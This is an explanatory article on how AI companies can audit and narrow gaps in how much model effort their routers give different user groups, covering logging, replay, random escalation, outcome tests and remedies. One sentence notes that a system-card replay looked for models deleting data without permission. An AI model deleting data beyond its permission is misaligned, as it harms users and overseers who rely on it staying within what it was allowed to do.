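The company that sent the tenant's answer can look up how much work went into it, while an outsider can only guess. The company's records can show the importance estimate, the tier, the length of the reasoning and what the tenant typed next.

A company loses much of this unless somebody decides in advance to keep it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that providers should put deliberate information-gathering ahead of enforcing particular fairness outcomes, because they can plan what to record before they know how people will use a system. For effort, the useful records would be these:

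| Record | What a company can compare between groups |
|---|---|
| The importance estimate and the exact text the router read | Whether requests with equal need get equal scores |
| The tier chosen and the reason for it | How often each group gets the stronger model |
| The model that actually answered | Whether usage limits or failures moved people to a weaker model afterwards |
| Reasoning length, searches and checks | How much work each group gets within the same tier |
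| What the user did next | Who asks again, complains or leaves |
| The user's plan and settings | How much of a gap comes from what people paid for or selected |
| The date and software version | Whether an update widened or narrowed a gap |

Some products already keep several of these records. According to LiteLLM's *Evaluate on Your Traffic*, the log entry for each routed request shows the tier, the cause of the choice and the model that replied. Customers can also inspect the classifier's input separately from the original request, according to LiteLLM's list of new features. The two can differ a lot because, by default, the classifier receives only 200 characters from each of the three user messages before the current one. A tenant's deadline could therefore be missing from the text it scored.

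### Why averages mislead

Providers can start by averaging these records by group, but the averages are hard to compare because groups ask for different things. Microsoft had this problem when it audited its search engine, Bing. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) used two weeks of logs from February 2016, covering 32 million views of results pages by 4 million people who had given their age and gender when they registered.

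Older users seemed much better served, since they rephrased fewer searches and more often clicked on a result and stayed there. But they also searched more often for a particular website (30%, compared with 13% for younger users), which is easy to find, and less often for something rare (30%, compared with 39%). The measures of satisfaction could also depend on age. One counted a click as successful if the person stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds, so a slow reader could seem satisfied with a useless page.

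To make the age groups more comparable, Mehrotra and colleagues kept only searches for a particular website in which people typed the same thing, saw the same results and ended on the same page. In the 1.2 million views that remained, the age groups differed much less. Two other methods still found older users slightly more satisfied. One of them found the same pattern at a competing search engine, so the researchers suspected some remaining difference between the groups rather than a fault in Bing. None of the methods found a gap between women and men.

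Such strict matching can hide the failures an auditor is looking for. The matched comparison left out searches that people gave up on, because they never reached the final page. The researchers also discarded anyone whose stated age or gender didn't match a prediction from their search history, which would remove a pensioner whose searches resemble a teenager's. An AI company would find it hard to copy the method, because two tenants will rarely describe their notices in the same words.

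### Why adjusting for the score doesn't work

A company could instead compare requests that its router scored as equally important, but this is the worst choice if the score itself causes the gap. The earlier router scored the second group's requests 0.3 too low. It escalated every request from either group that scored above the bar and none that scored below, so among requests with the same score, the gap in escalation is exactly zero.

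*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) deals with this mistake and its opposite. An auditor who adjusts for too few factors mistakes different needs for bias, while adjusting for too many hides real bias. A company can safely adjust for information its router didn't produce. For instance, people could read a standard English version of each request and record whether it mentions a deadline and what the writer might lose. This takes time, and the readers may be prejudiced, but their errors don't come from the router.

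### Running the same request at every tier

A replay avoids much of the problem by comparing each request with itself. The company takes a sample of past requests, answers each one again with the strongest tier, and grades both answers without telling the grader which is which. For each group it can then calculate

benefit lost = average of (quality at the strongest tier − quality at the tier used) × *L*

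where *L* is again the loss to the person from a bad answer.

Suppose two groups asked similar questions with equal stakes. The first group got good answers 70% of the time and would have got them 78% of the time from the strongest tier. For the second group, the figures are 64% and 76%. The second group therefore got good answers 6 percentage points less often. Two of those points would remain if everyone got the strongest tier, so they come from the model itself. The other four come from the choice of tier, which lowered the first group's rate by 8 points and the second group's by 12.

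If the groups' questions differ, one group may lose more because stronger models help more with what it asks. The company should then count only the requests worth escalating, where (*q* − *r*) × *L* was greater than the cost. A perfect router would lose nothing on these, whatever each group asks. To identify them, the company would need to answer each request several times, because the difference between one good answer and one bad one could be luck.

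LiteLLM sells something close to this, called "shadow evaluation". Lo's *Shadow Evaluations* describes how the software copies a sample of live requests, gets a second answer that the user never sees, and has a language model compare the two. Before adopting the router, a customer can compare the answers it would give with those of the current model. The reverse mode, which compares the answers the router served with those of a fixed model, such as the company's strongest, is closer to what a fairness audit needs.

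On 143 of LiteLLM's own requests, the router's answer matched or beat the current model's 88.1% of the time, and the judging cost $1.55. The results come with a breakdown by complexity tier but not by type of user. A customer could compare groups by running a separate test for each team or user, but 143 requests would be too few to detect small gaps. If half came from each of two groups, the groups' rates would have to differ by more than 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

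Lo treats every tie as equal quality at a lower price, but answers can also tie because both are useless. This matters most for people whom every model serves badly. If the small and large models both misread a dialect, the judge's results will include many ties and the router will seem to be doing well. LiteLLM has since added an optional 1-to-5 grade for each answer, which can distinguish two good answers from two bad ones.

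Laboratories can replay requests on a much larger scale. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 past programming tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, and had two models redo that step. OpenAI was looking for misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, but the same method could also compare effort levels.

A replay can't reproduce everything in the original conversation. Many of the tasks OpenAI replayed used tools, so it had another model simulate the tools' responses. A judge asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. A replay also covers only one step, because nobody knows what a tenant would have typed after a better answer.

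### Escalating at random

To find out, a company has to give some people the better answer. It can send a small random share of conversations to the stronger tier, whatever their scores, and compare them with the rest:

gain for a group = (average result when escalated at random) − (average result otherwise)

A provider can randomly give some conversations more effort than the router would have chosen, without giving any conversation less. If a company has always sent halting English to its cheapest model, this gives it the missing records of how its other models answer such messages. The company should randomise whole conversations rather than single messages, because the first answer affects everything after it.

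Suppose escalation raises the share of good answers from 60% to 80% in one group, and the company wants to know whether the other group's gain differs by 2 points. It needs about 15,700 conversations in each of four sets (two groups, with and without escalation). That is far more conversations than a small firm would have, but the extra computing would cost only about $940 if each conversation is a single request and the stronger model costs three cents more per request.

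Grading nearly 63,000 answers is more work, so a company may prefer to count how often people ask again, which can give a badly wrong result. Suppose the stronger model cuts bad answers from 40% to 20% in both groups and, as in the earlier example, people retry after half of bad answers in the first group and a tenth in the second. Retries fall from 20% to 10% in the first group and from 4% to 2% in the second. The stronger model appears to help the first group five times as much, so a company might conclude that the second group hardly needs it.

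The proportions are more informative, since retries halve in both groups. But comparing them works only if people rarely retry after a good answer and notice bad ones equally often whichever model wrote them. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so grading a sample of answers is still worthwhile.

### Looking at the borderline cases

The third test comes from research on lending. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) credits it to the economist Gary Becker, who suggested looking at how decisions turn out instead of at approval rates. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally reliable minority applicants.

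For an AI system, the equivalent of repayment is how much each escalated request gained from the stronger tier. The company takes the requests that scored just high enough for escalation and calculates, for each group,

gain at the bar = average of (quality at the stronger tier − quality at the weaker tier) × *L*

If the second group's figure is higher, its requests had to be more serious to get the same treatment. In the earlier case, where the second group's score was 0.3 too low, borderline requests have a need of 0.5 in the first group and 0.8 in the second, so the test detects the error.

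It's tempting to use every escalated request, because there are many more of them. Here are three invented groups, with gains measured in points of harm prevented:

| Group | Escalated requests | Average gain | Gain of the least urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 gain 6 points, 10 gain 30 | 18 | 6 |
| B | 10 gain 6 points, 30 gain 30 | 24 | 6 |
| C | 15 gain 12 points, 5 gain 30 | 16.5 | 12 |

Judging by the averages, group B faced the highest bar and group C the lowest. But A and B faced the same bar, and B simply had more emergencies. Group C seems to have faced a bar twice as high, which its small number of emergencies conceals. (To be sure, the company should check that C had requests worth between 6 and 12 points that the router turned down. If there were none, the bar could have been the same.)

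This flaw is called infra-marginality, because the average includes clear-cut cases, far from the margin where decisions are close. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) found, using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, that it could produce misleading results in practice. In medicine, if Black patients' COVID-19 tests come back positive more often, doctors may be testing them only when they seem very likely to be ill. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) notes that infection rates were also much higher in Black populations, which could produce the same pattern even if doctors applied the same standard to everyone.

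Researchers who study the police have no record of how suspicious each officer was, so they have to infer how much suspicion officers needed before they acted, using a statistical model that takes considerable expertise. An AI company that gives each request an explicit importance score can select the requests that scored near the cutoff. It still needs an answer from both tiers for each of these requests, which it can get by replaying them.

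Providers may have few borderline requests to compare. LiteLLM reports that 95% of 272,876 requests over about four months never reached the strongest tier, so about 13,600 did. If one in 20 of those was borderline, there would be only about 680 to divide between groups.

The outcome test also misses a router that scores one group's messages less accurately but sensibly adjusts for its uncertainty. In the earlier example of a noisy score, borderline requests have an average need of 0.5 in both groups, so the test detects no problem. Yet that router denies the stronger model to nearly half of the people in the second group who should get it. A replay can find these people because it includes requests that scored well below the bar.

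### When the company doesn't know who its users are

All of these comparisons require sorting requests into groups, and a company may not know its users' race, education or first language. A voluntary survey is the most open way to find out, and it lets people refuse. But the people who answer may be the ones who trust the company, and a tenant who is behind on rent and has an uncertain immigration status has good reasons not to trust it.

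Names are easier to collect, but in 2024 ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats. Names also suggest some traits much better than others.

A language model can guess users' age, gender and country from their messages. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested this with Llama 3.3 70B on chat histories, after removing everything people had said outright about themselves. It scored the guesses using F1, which is 1 when a model finds every member of a group and includes no one else. The model scored 0.51 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.86 for country, compared with 0.23, 0.52 and 0.26 for always guessing the most common answer.

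Wrong labels make a gap look smaller. If a share *e* of the people in each of two labelled groups really belong to the other, then

measured gap = (1 − 2*e*) × true gap

so with a fifth of the labels wrong, a 10-point gap looks like 6. This assumes that the errors are random, and *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* found that they weren't. They fell mostly on people who don't fit stereotypes, such as women in technical jobs and older people who use a lot of technology. The model also needed more of a woman's chat history than a man's to settle on the right gender (37% and 21% on average), so it may do worse with someone who asks a single question and leaves.

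A stereotyped guess is sometimes what an auditor wants. If an assistant gives less effort to people who sound like women, an auditor could detect that quite well using a model that labels people by how they sound, but couldn't use those labels to find out how the assistant treats women in general.

Guessing also poses a privacy risk that surveys don't. *DAIQ* (2025), a study of how models infer such traits from questions, warns that stored guesses can become hidden profiles that users can't inspect, correct or opt out of. It concludes that the only reliable protection is for the model not to guess. A company that guesses anyway could limit the harm by labelling only a sample, keeping the labels away from the assistant, and deleting them once it has the totals, but it would still be inferring things that people chose not to tell it.

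Comparing answer quality by region is less intrusive than identifying each user's group, but much cruder. Suppose a group makes up 60% of users in one city and 20% in another. A 10-point gap in quality between people in and outside the group would appear as only a 4-point gap between the cities, and many other differences between the cities could explain it.

A company may be able to detect a problem like the tenant's without knowing who its users are. Halting English shows in the message itself, so a program can sort requests by missing words or dialect grammar without guessing the writer's ethnicity. Some of those messages will come from native speakers typing in a hurry, but if they get worse answers than other people with equal need, that is also a gap. A company facing a legal complaint about ethnic discrimination would still need to know which groups are affected.

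### OpenAI's study of names

OpenAI published the first large fairness study based on real chats, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, in October 2024. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. They had six models answer prompts again with different names attached, as if ChatGPT had stored the user's name. The names were typical of women or men, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. GPT-4o then compared the answers, both for random chats and within 66 common tasks, such as writing a CV or debugging code.

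GPT-4o mini, then OpenAI's most widely used model, showed no statistically significant difference by gender or race in ratings such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.

They also measured harmful stereotypes, such as suggesting a teaching project to Ashley and an engineering project to Anthony. A model that picks at random will sometimes do this by accident, so they subtracted the reverse cases:

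net rate = (share of pairs that fit the stereotype) − (share that reverse it)

If each name gets each project half the time, a quarter of pairs fit the stereotype and a quarter reverse it, so the net rate is zero. For gender, every model's net rate was below 0.1% in random chats. Rates were highest in open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Four models had rates roughly 3 to 12 times as high before their last stage of training.

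This is good evidence that a name alone made little difference to those models. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes agreed closely with people's, with a correlation of 0.86, but agreement was weaker for race, and only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white names. Stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in a profile, which came with an instruction that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

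We can't learn much about the tenant from the study. It covered only paying subscribers, used only the first message of each chat, and predates ChatGPT's automatic switching between models. Most importantly, it changed only the name, so the tenant's message would have been in the same halting English every time. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't measure the effects of how people write or what they ask about.

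OpenAI still runs a smaller version of the stereotype test, described in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. It uses more than 600 prompts, chosen because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. The test compares answers to male and female names, and OpenAI divides the result by ten to allow for the difficulty of the prompts. The test doesn't measure whether one group gets better answers.

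OpenAI also published a study of political bias in October 2025, which reported 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). For GPT-6 Astra, the company measured factual errors in conversations that users had flagged as wrong, which leaves out people who don't recognise a wrong answer. But no AI laboratory seems to have published a comparison of how much effort its systems give to different groups of users.

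## What narrows the gaps, and at what cost?

Suppose a company finds in its records that tenants who write halting English get worse advice than other tenants. The easiest thing to change is the score its router gives each message.

Prompt length is an obvious signal to drop. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, point out that "Is this contract valid?" is four words long but may need legal expertise, while pulling every email address out of a long document is easy. Of Koul's four measures, only length consistently sent non-standard English to weaker models.

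But dropping length from a router's score can make the router fairer without making it more useful. Neither of the tenant's messages contains any of Bifrost's keywords, so only length separates their scores. Without it, both score zero and go to the weakest model. Replacing length with a readability formula could also reverse the error instead of removing it, since Flesch-Kincaid moved learners' sentences up more often than down.

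Scoring the meaning of a message is more promising. Elbakoury and colleagues give a sample instruction for a small model to label a request easy, medium or hard and to state its risk separately. Such a model might recognise that "say i out in 14 day" describes a deadline, but it might misread the phrase if it has seen little similar writing. As a precaution, a system could restate each message in standard English for the router only. Restating didn't close the gap in answers in Lin and colleagues' tests, but routing requires only the gist, and the model that answers would still receive the tenant's own words.

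*Prompt Fairness* (2025) tried neutral wording on the answering model, combined with a majority vote over several answers. The largest divergence between different groups' answers fell by about a fifth, from 0.28 to 0.22, but the method requires generating several answers to every question. Lower divergence means only that the answers are more alike, so two groups could still converge on equally poor advice.

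### Asking before judging

When a message is too short or unclear to judge, the assistant can ask what the notice says and when it arrived. The earlier example of a noisy score gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. Suppose the user's reply gives the router a second reading of the need, as noisy as the first but with independent errors. The share of the second group's requests wrongly held back then falls from 14.1% to 10.4%, and the chance of missing someone with a very serious need (2 on that scale) falls from 16% to 4%.

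Asking a clarifying question takes almost no computing, but the user has to reply, and some will leave instead. Questions can also create a new gap in service quality. Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked information more often when shoppers wrote in Indian or Singaporean English, so those shoppers had to do more work. A company should count how many questions each group has to answer and how many people leave after being asked one. It could also include a useful provisional answer with each question, so that a tenant who doesn't reply at least has the number for free legal help.

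### Checking the draft

A system can also judge the answer instead of the question. *FairTutor* (Xu, 2026) describes a tutoring system in which a cheap model, Qwen3-8B, drafts a reply and then scores it for correctness, clarity and five other qualities. If the draft is good enough, the student gets it. If it nearly passes, the cheap model revises it. If it still falls short, GPT-5 writes the reply.

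Xu compared this with four simpler systems on 50 invented student questions:

| System | Average quality (1 to 5) | Questions sent to GPT-5 | Cost, compared with always using GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-5 | 4.87 | 100% | 100% |
| Always the cheap model | 4.40 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Router that judges difficulty | 4.54 | 34% | 39.7% |
| Simple cascade | 4.70 | 28% | 32.0% |
| FairTutor | 4.76 | 18% | 28.4% |

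FairTutor closed about three-quarters of the gap between the cheap model and GPT-5 while sending GPT-5 about half as many questions as the difficulty router did. A stricter pass mark reduced the remaining gap from 0.11 to 0.08 and raised the cost to about a third of GPT-5's.

This is a small test, and GPT-5 graded the final answers, including its own. DeepSeek-V4 ranked the five systems in the same order, but its scores agreed only moderately with GPT-5's. The costs exclude the calls that check the drafts, though the cheap model makes those calls. Most importantly, Xu compared students who have access to different models, not students who write differently.

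The approach could still help the tenant, because a checker can look for details such as the real deadline and a source of legal help. It fails when the checker accepts bad drafts. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend measuring errors among the accepted answers, since a checker that passes nearly everything keeps costs low and makes the system look successful.

### Quotas and fairness constraints

The company could leave the scores alone and set a quota that gives each group the same share of escalations to the stronger model. In the example where the router scored one group 0.3 too low, a quota completely offsets the error, because the groups have equal need and the router still ranks each group's requests in the right order.

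A quota helps less when the score is noisy. Raising the second group's escalation rate from 24.0% to 30.9% lowers the share wrongly held back from 14.1% to 11.0%, but raises the share escalated unnecessarily from 7.2% to 11.0%. The clarifying question did better on both measures because it added information. In Hossen and colleagues' tests, where the languages did differ in how much they gained, equal quotas raised accuracy for the worst-served language in only one of nine settings and lowered it in five.

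*Fair and Carbon-Aware LLM Routing for Web Services* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, ACM Web Conference 2026) builds fairness into a router that also tries to cut carbon emissions. According to Koul, it argues that saving energy can leave users in some regions or languages with worse service, and it adds a constraint on how service is distributed. *Context Is Not Free* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fairness term as balancing model capacity across user groups. Balancing capacity is closer to equalizing effort than to equalizing answer quality.

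Zhang, Yan and colleagues tested the same router in simulations based on real conversations, but they left out the fairness term because their data had no group labels, an obstacle many companies would also face. Without that term, the router emitted about 45% less carbon than a system that mostly kept each conversation on one model in one place, and its predicted answer quality was 2% to 3% lower. These figures average over all users, so they don't show which users lost quality or what trade-offs protecting them would involve.

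A constraint can instead apply to answer quality. Elbakoury and colleagues show why an overall average isn't enough. Suppose the strongest model is always right and the cheap one is right 99% of the time, but all of its errors fall on one kind of question about mixing medicines. Sending everything to the cheap model meets a target of 99% quality and gives every person with that question a wrong answer. They propose a separate minimum for each group of requests *s*:

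average quality for *s* ≥ minimum for *s*

*RouteNLP* (2026) recommends sending a group's requests to a stronger model when the quality of its answers falls below a threshold. This saves less money than setting a single overall target, and the company has to choose the groups and keep measuring quality in each one. A group's average can also stay above the threshold even when some of its answers are bad.

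The wording of the minimum matters too. If the strongest model is right 99% of the time, a minimum of "95% of the strongest model's accuracy" allows accuracy to fall to 94.05%. The error rate could then rise from 1% to nearly 6%.

Setting a minimum quality for each request, instead of for a group's average, can direct effort to requests that gain little from it. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example with two kinds of request. A stronger model would raise quality from 0.79 to 0.80 for the first kind and from 0.81 to 1.00 for the second. A minimum of 0.80 requires the stronger model for the first kind but not for the second, which would gain 19 times as much.

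### A minimum for serious topics

A company that doesn't know which groups its users belong to may still be able to recognise a question about health, housing or benefits. According to Elbakoury and colleagues, many companies already have a fixed rule that sends medical, legal and financial questions to a stronger model, even when the questions look simple.

At their illustrative prices, a thousand typical requests cost $15 with the strongest model and 60 cents with the cheapest. If a router escalates 5% of them to the strongest model, the total is $1.32. If the company also escalates every question on a protected topic, and these make up another 10% of requests, the total rises to $2.76. That is roughly double, but still less than a fifth of the cost of giving everyone the strongest model. The total would rise further if the protected questions were longer than average, as hard questions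 often are.

The rule works only if the system recognises the topic. If the system looks for words like "eviction" or "tenancy", it will miss a tenant who doesn't know them and writes "landlord put paper on door". The gap would then come from the topic detector instead of the importance score. The company should test the detector with paired messages, just as it would test a router.

Current routers treat topics differently in ways that accuracy doesn't explain. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) compared how often two routers sent exam questions on sensitive and other subjects to a stronger model, after matching for length. The rates differed by 13 to 42 percentage points. The largest gap was in psychology, which RouteLLM escalated less often than non-sensitive subjects. If the routers had escalated the questions where the stronger model helped most, the differences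 would have been 1 to 11 points.

The same study raises a privacy concern. If every benefits question goes to the strongest model, anyone who can see which model answered, for instance in a billing log, can make a better guess at what the person asked.

OpenAI once had such a rule, which routed sensitive conversations, including those with users who showed signs of mental distress, to a reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that this stopped for free and Go users when OpenAI removed automatic switching in December 2025, partly because OpenAI considered the newer Instant model better at handling such conversations. That may be a good reason to drop a rule, since the aim is a good answer, whichever model gives it. But a company that does so has to keep checking the cheaper model's answers on those topics.

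### When the strongest model is part of the problem

Sending more requests to the best model can improve everyone's answers while widening the gap. In Koul's test, moving from the 8B model to Claude Opus raised accuracy by 28 points in standard English, 20 in African American English and 23 in Indian English. Speakers of both dialects would still be better served by Claude Opus, but no router could give them the accuracy that standard English speakers get, because none of the three models reaches it in either dialect.

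The same limit applies to a quality minimum. Claude Opus answered 48% of the Indian English questions correctly, so the company couldn't have met a 55% minimum with any of the models.

Closing that gap probably requires training the model on more varieties of English. Training is expensive up front, but the company doesn't have to pay again for every message, as it does for extra reasoning. A program could cheaply convert existing training questions into dialect, but a model might then learn the program's rules instead of how people write. As in Han's experiment with Korean dialects, a company could mistake this for success if its test counts the same words that the program inserts. Real speakers should therefore write the test questions, even if a program writes some of the training data.

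Mire and colleagues found that reward models are weak at scoring African American English, so later training can also work against the new examples. A model that learns a dialect from many examples might start replying in it, which someone who asked for help with a formal letter wouldn't want.

### Leaving it to the user

Users can correct some mistakes themselves if the product lets them choose more effort. *RouteNLP* recommends that organisations disclose which tier of model they use, so that people at least know when they got the cheaper one.

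Few people chose reasoning by hand when ChatGPT first offered it. Willison (2025) quotes figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave shortly after GPT-5 came out in August 2025:

| | Used a reasoning model on a given day, before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers | 7% | 24% |

The figures from before GPT-5 are a better guide to how often people chose reasoning themselves, because GPT-5 introduced automatic switching and Altman didn't separate it from manual choice. Some people who didn't choose reasoning one day may have used it on another, and many had no question that needed it. Still, even among paying ChatGPT users, 93% didn't use a reasoning model on a typical day.

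The figures don't show who those users were, but opt-in effort probably favours confident, well-informed users. To press the button, a user has to know what it does, suspect that the first answer is inadequate and feel entitled to ask for more. As with retries, even a button that works perfectly will widen the gap between two groups if one uses it more often after a poor answer.

Automatic escalation after a repeated question saves people from finding the button, but they still have to notice that something is wrong. It's better to escalate at the first sign of trouble than later, because a new model must process the whole history again, which takes more computation as the conversation grows. *Context Is Not Free* found that 40% of requests in one collection of conversations came with at least 4,000 tokens of history. For histories of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, reprocessing typically more than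 tripled a request's carbon emissions.

A company could make full answers the default on serious topics and offer a button for a shorter one. Someone who never changes the settings would then spend an extra minute reading, but wouldn't miss a deadline because a short answer left it out.

### Matching remedies to causes

Most of these remedies work well against one cause of unequal answers and poorly against another:

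| Cause | How it shows up | What fits | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is too low for one group (a shifted signal) | That group's borderline requests gain more from the stronger model | Remove or correct the signal; quotas, if needs are equal | An opt-in button |
| The score is noisy for one group | Many of its low-scoring requests would have gained | Clarifying questions; checking drafts | Adding a fixed amount to the score |
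| The score predicts the wrong thing | It predicts clicks or spending well but need badly | Retraining on answer quality and stakes | More data of the same kind |
| The model is biased | The gap remains when everyone gets the strongest model | Training on more varieties of English | Changing the router |

If a score is noisy and the company can't get better information, it can only send more requests to a stronger model. Elbakoury and colleagues work out an extreme case in which the router can't tell requests apart at all. The cheap model is right 90% of the time, the strongest is right 99% of the time, and the target is 98%. The company must then send 89% of requests to the strongest model. If that model is 25 times the price of the cheap one, the company saves only about a tenth of the cost.

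Retraining on a better target can work very well. In the hospital program that predicted costs, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues found that predicting health as well as cost reduced this excess illness by 84%. For a router, the better target is graded answers, which are expensive to collect. Moslem and Kelleher describe Meta-Router, a method that combines a small set of reliable labels with many cheap preference votes and corrects for the bias in the votes.

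Graded answers can also mislead if each model answers only once. Suppose a small model succeeds on a question 60% of the time, a larger one succeeds 90% of the time, and the company wants a success rate of at least 85%. If the company labels the question with the cheapest model that succeeded in a single trial, it will choose the small model 60% of the time, although only the larger one is good enough. Repeating each trial makes this error less likely but costs several times as much.

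A company can test many of these changes before any user sees them. LiteLLM's shadow evaluations can now run several router settings on the same live requests, so a company could compare its current rule with one that ignores length. A clarifying question is harder to test this way, because the company would have to guess how the tenant would have replied.
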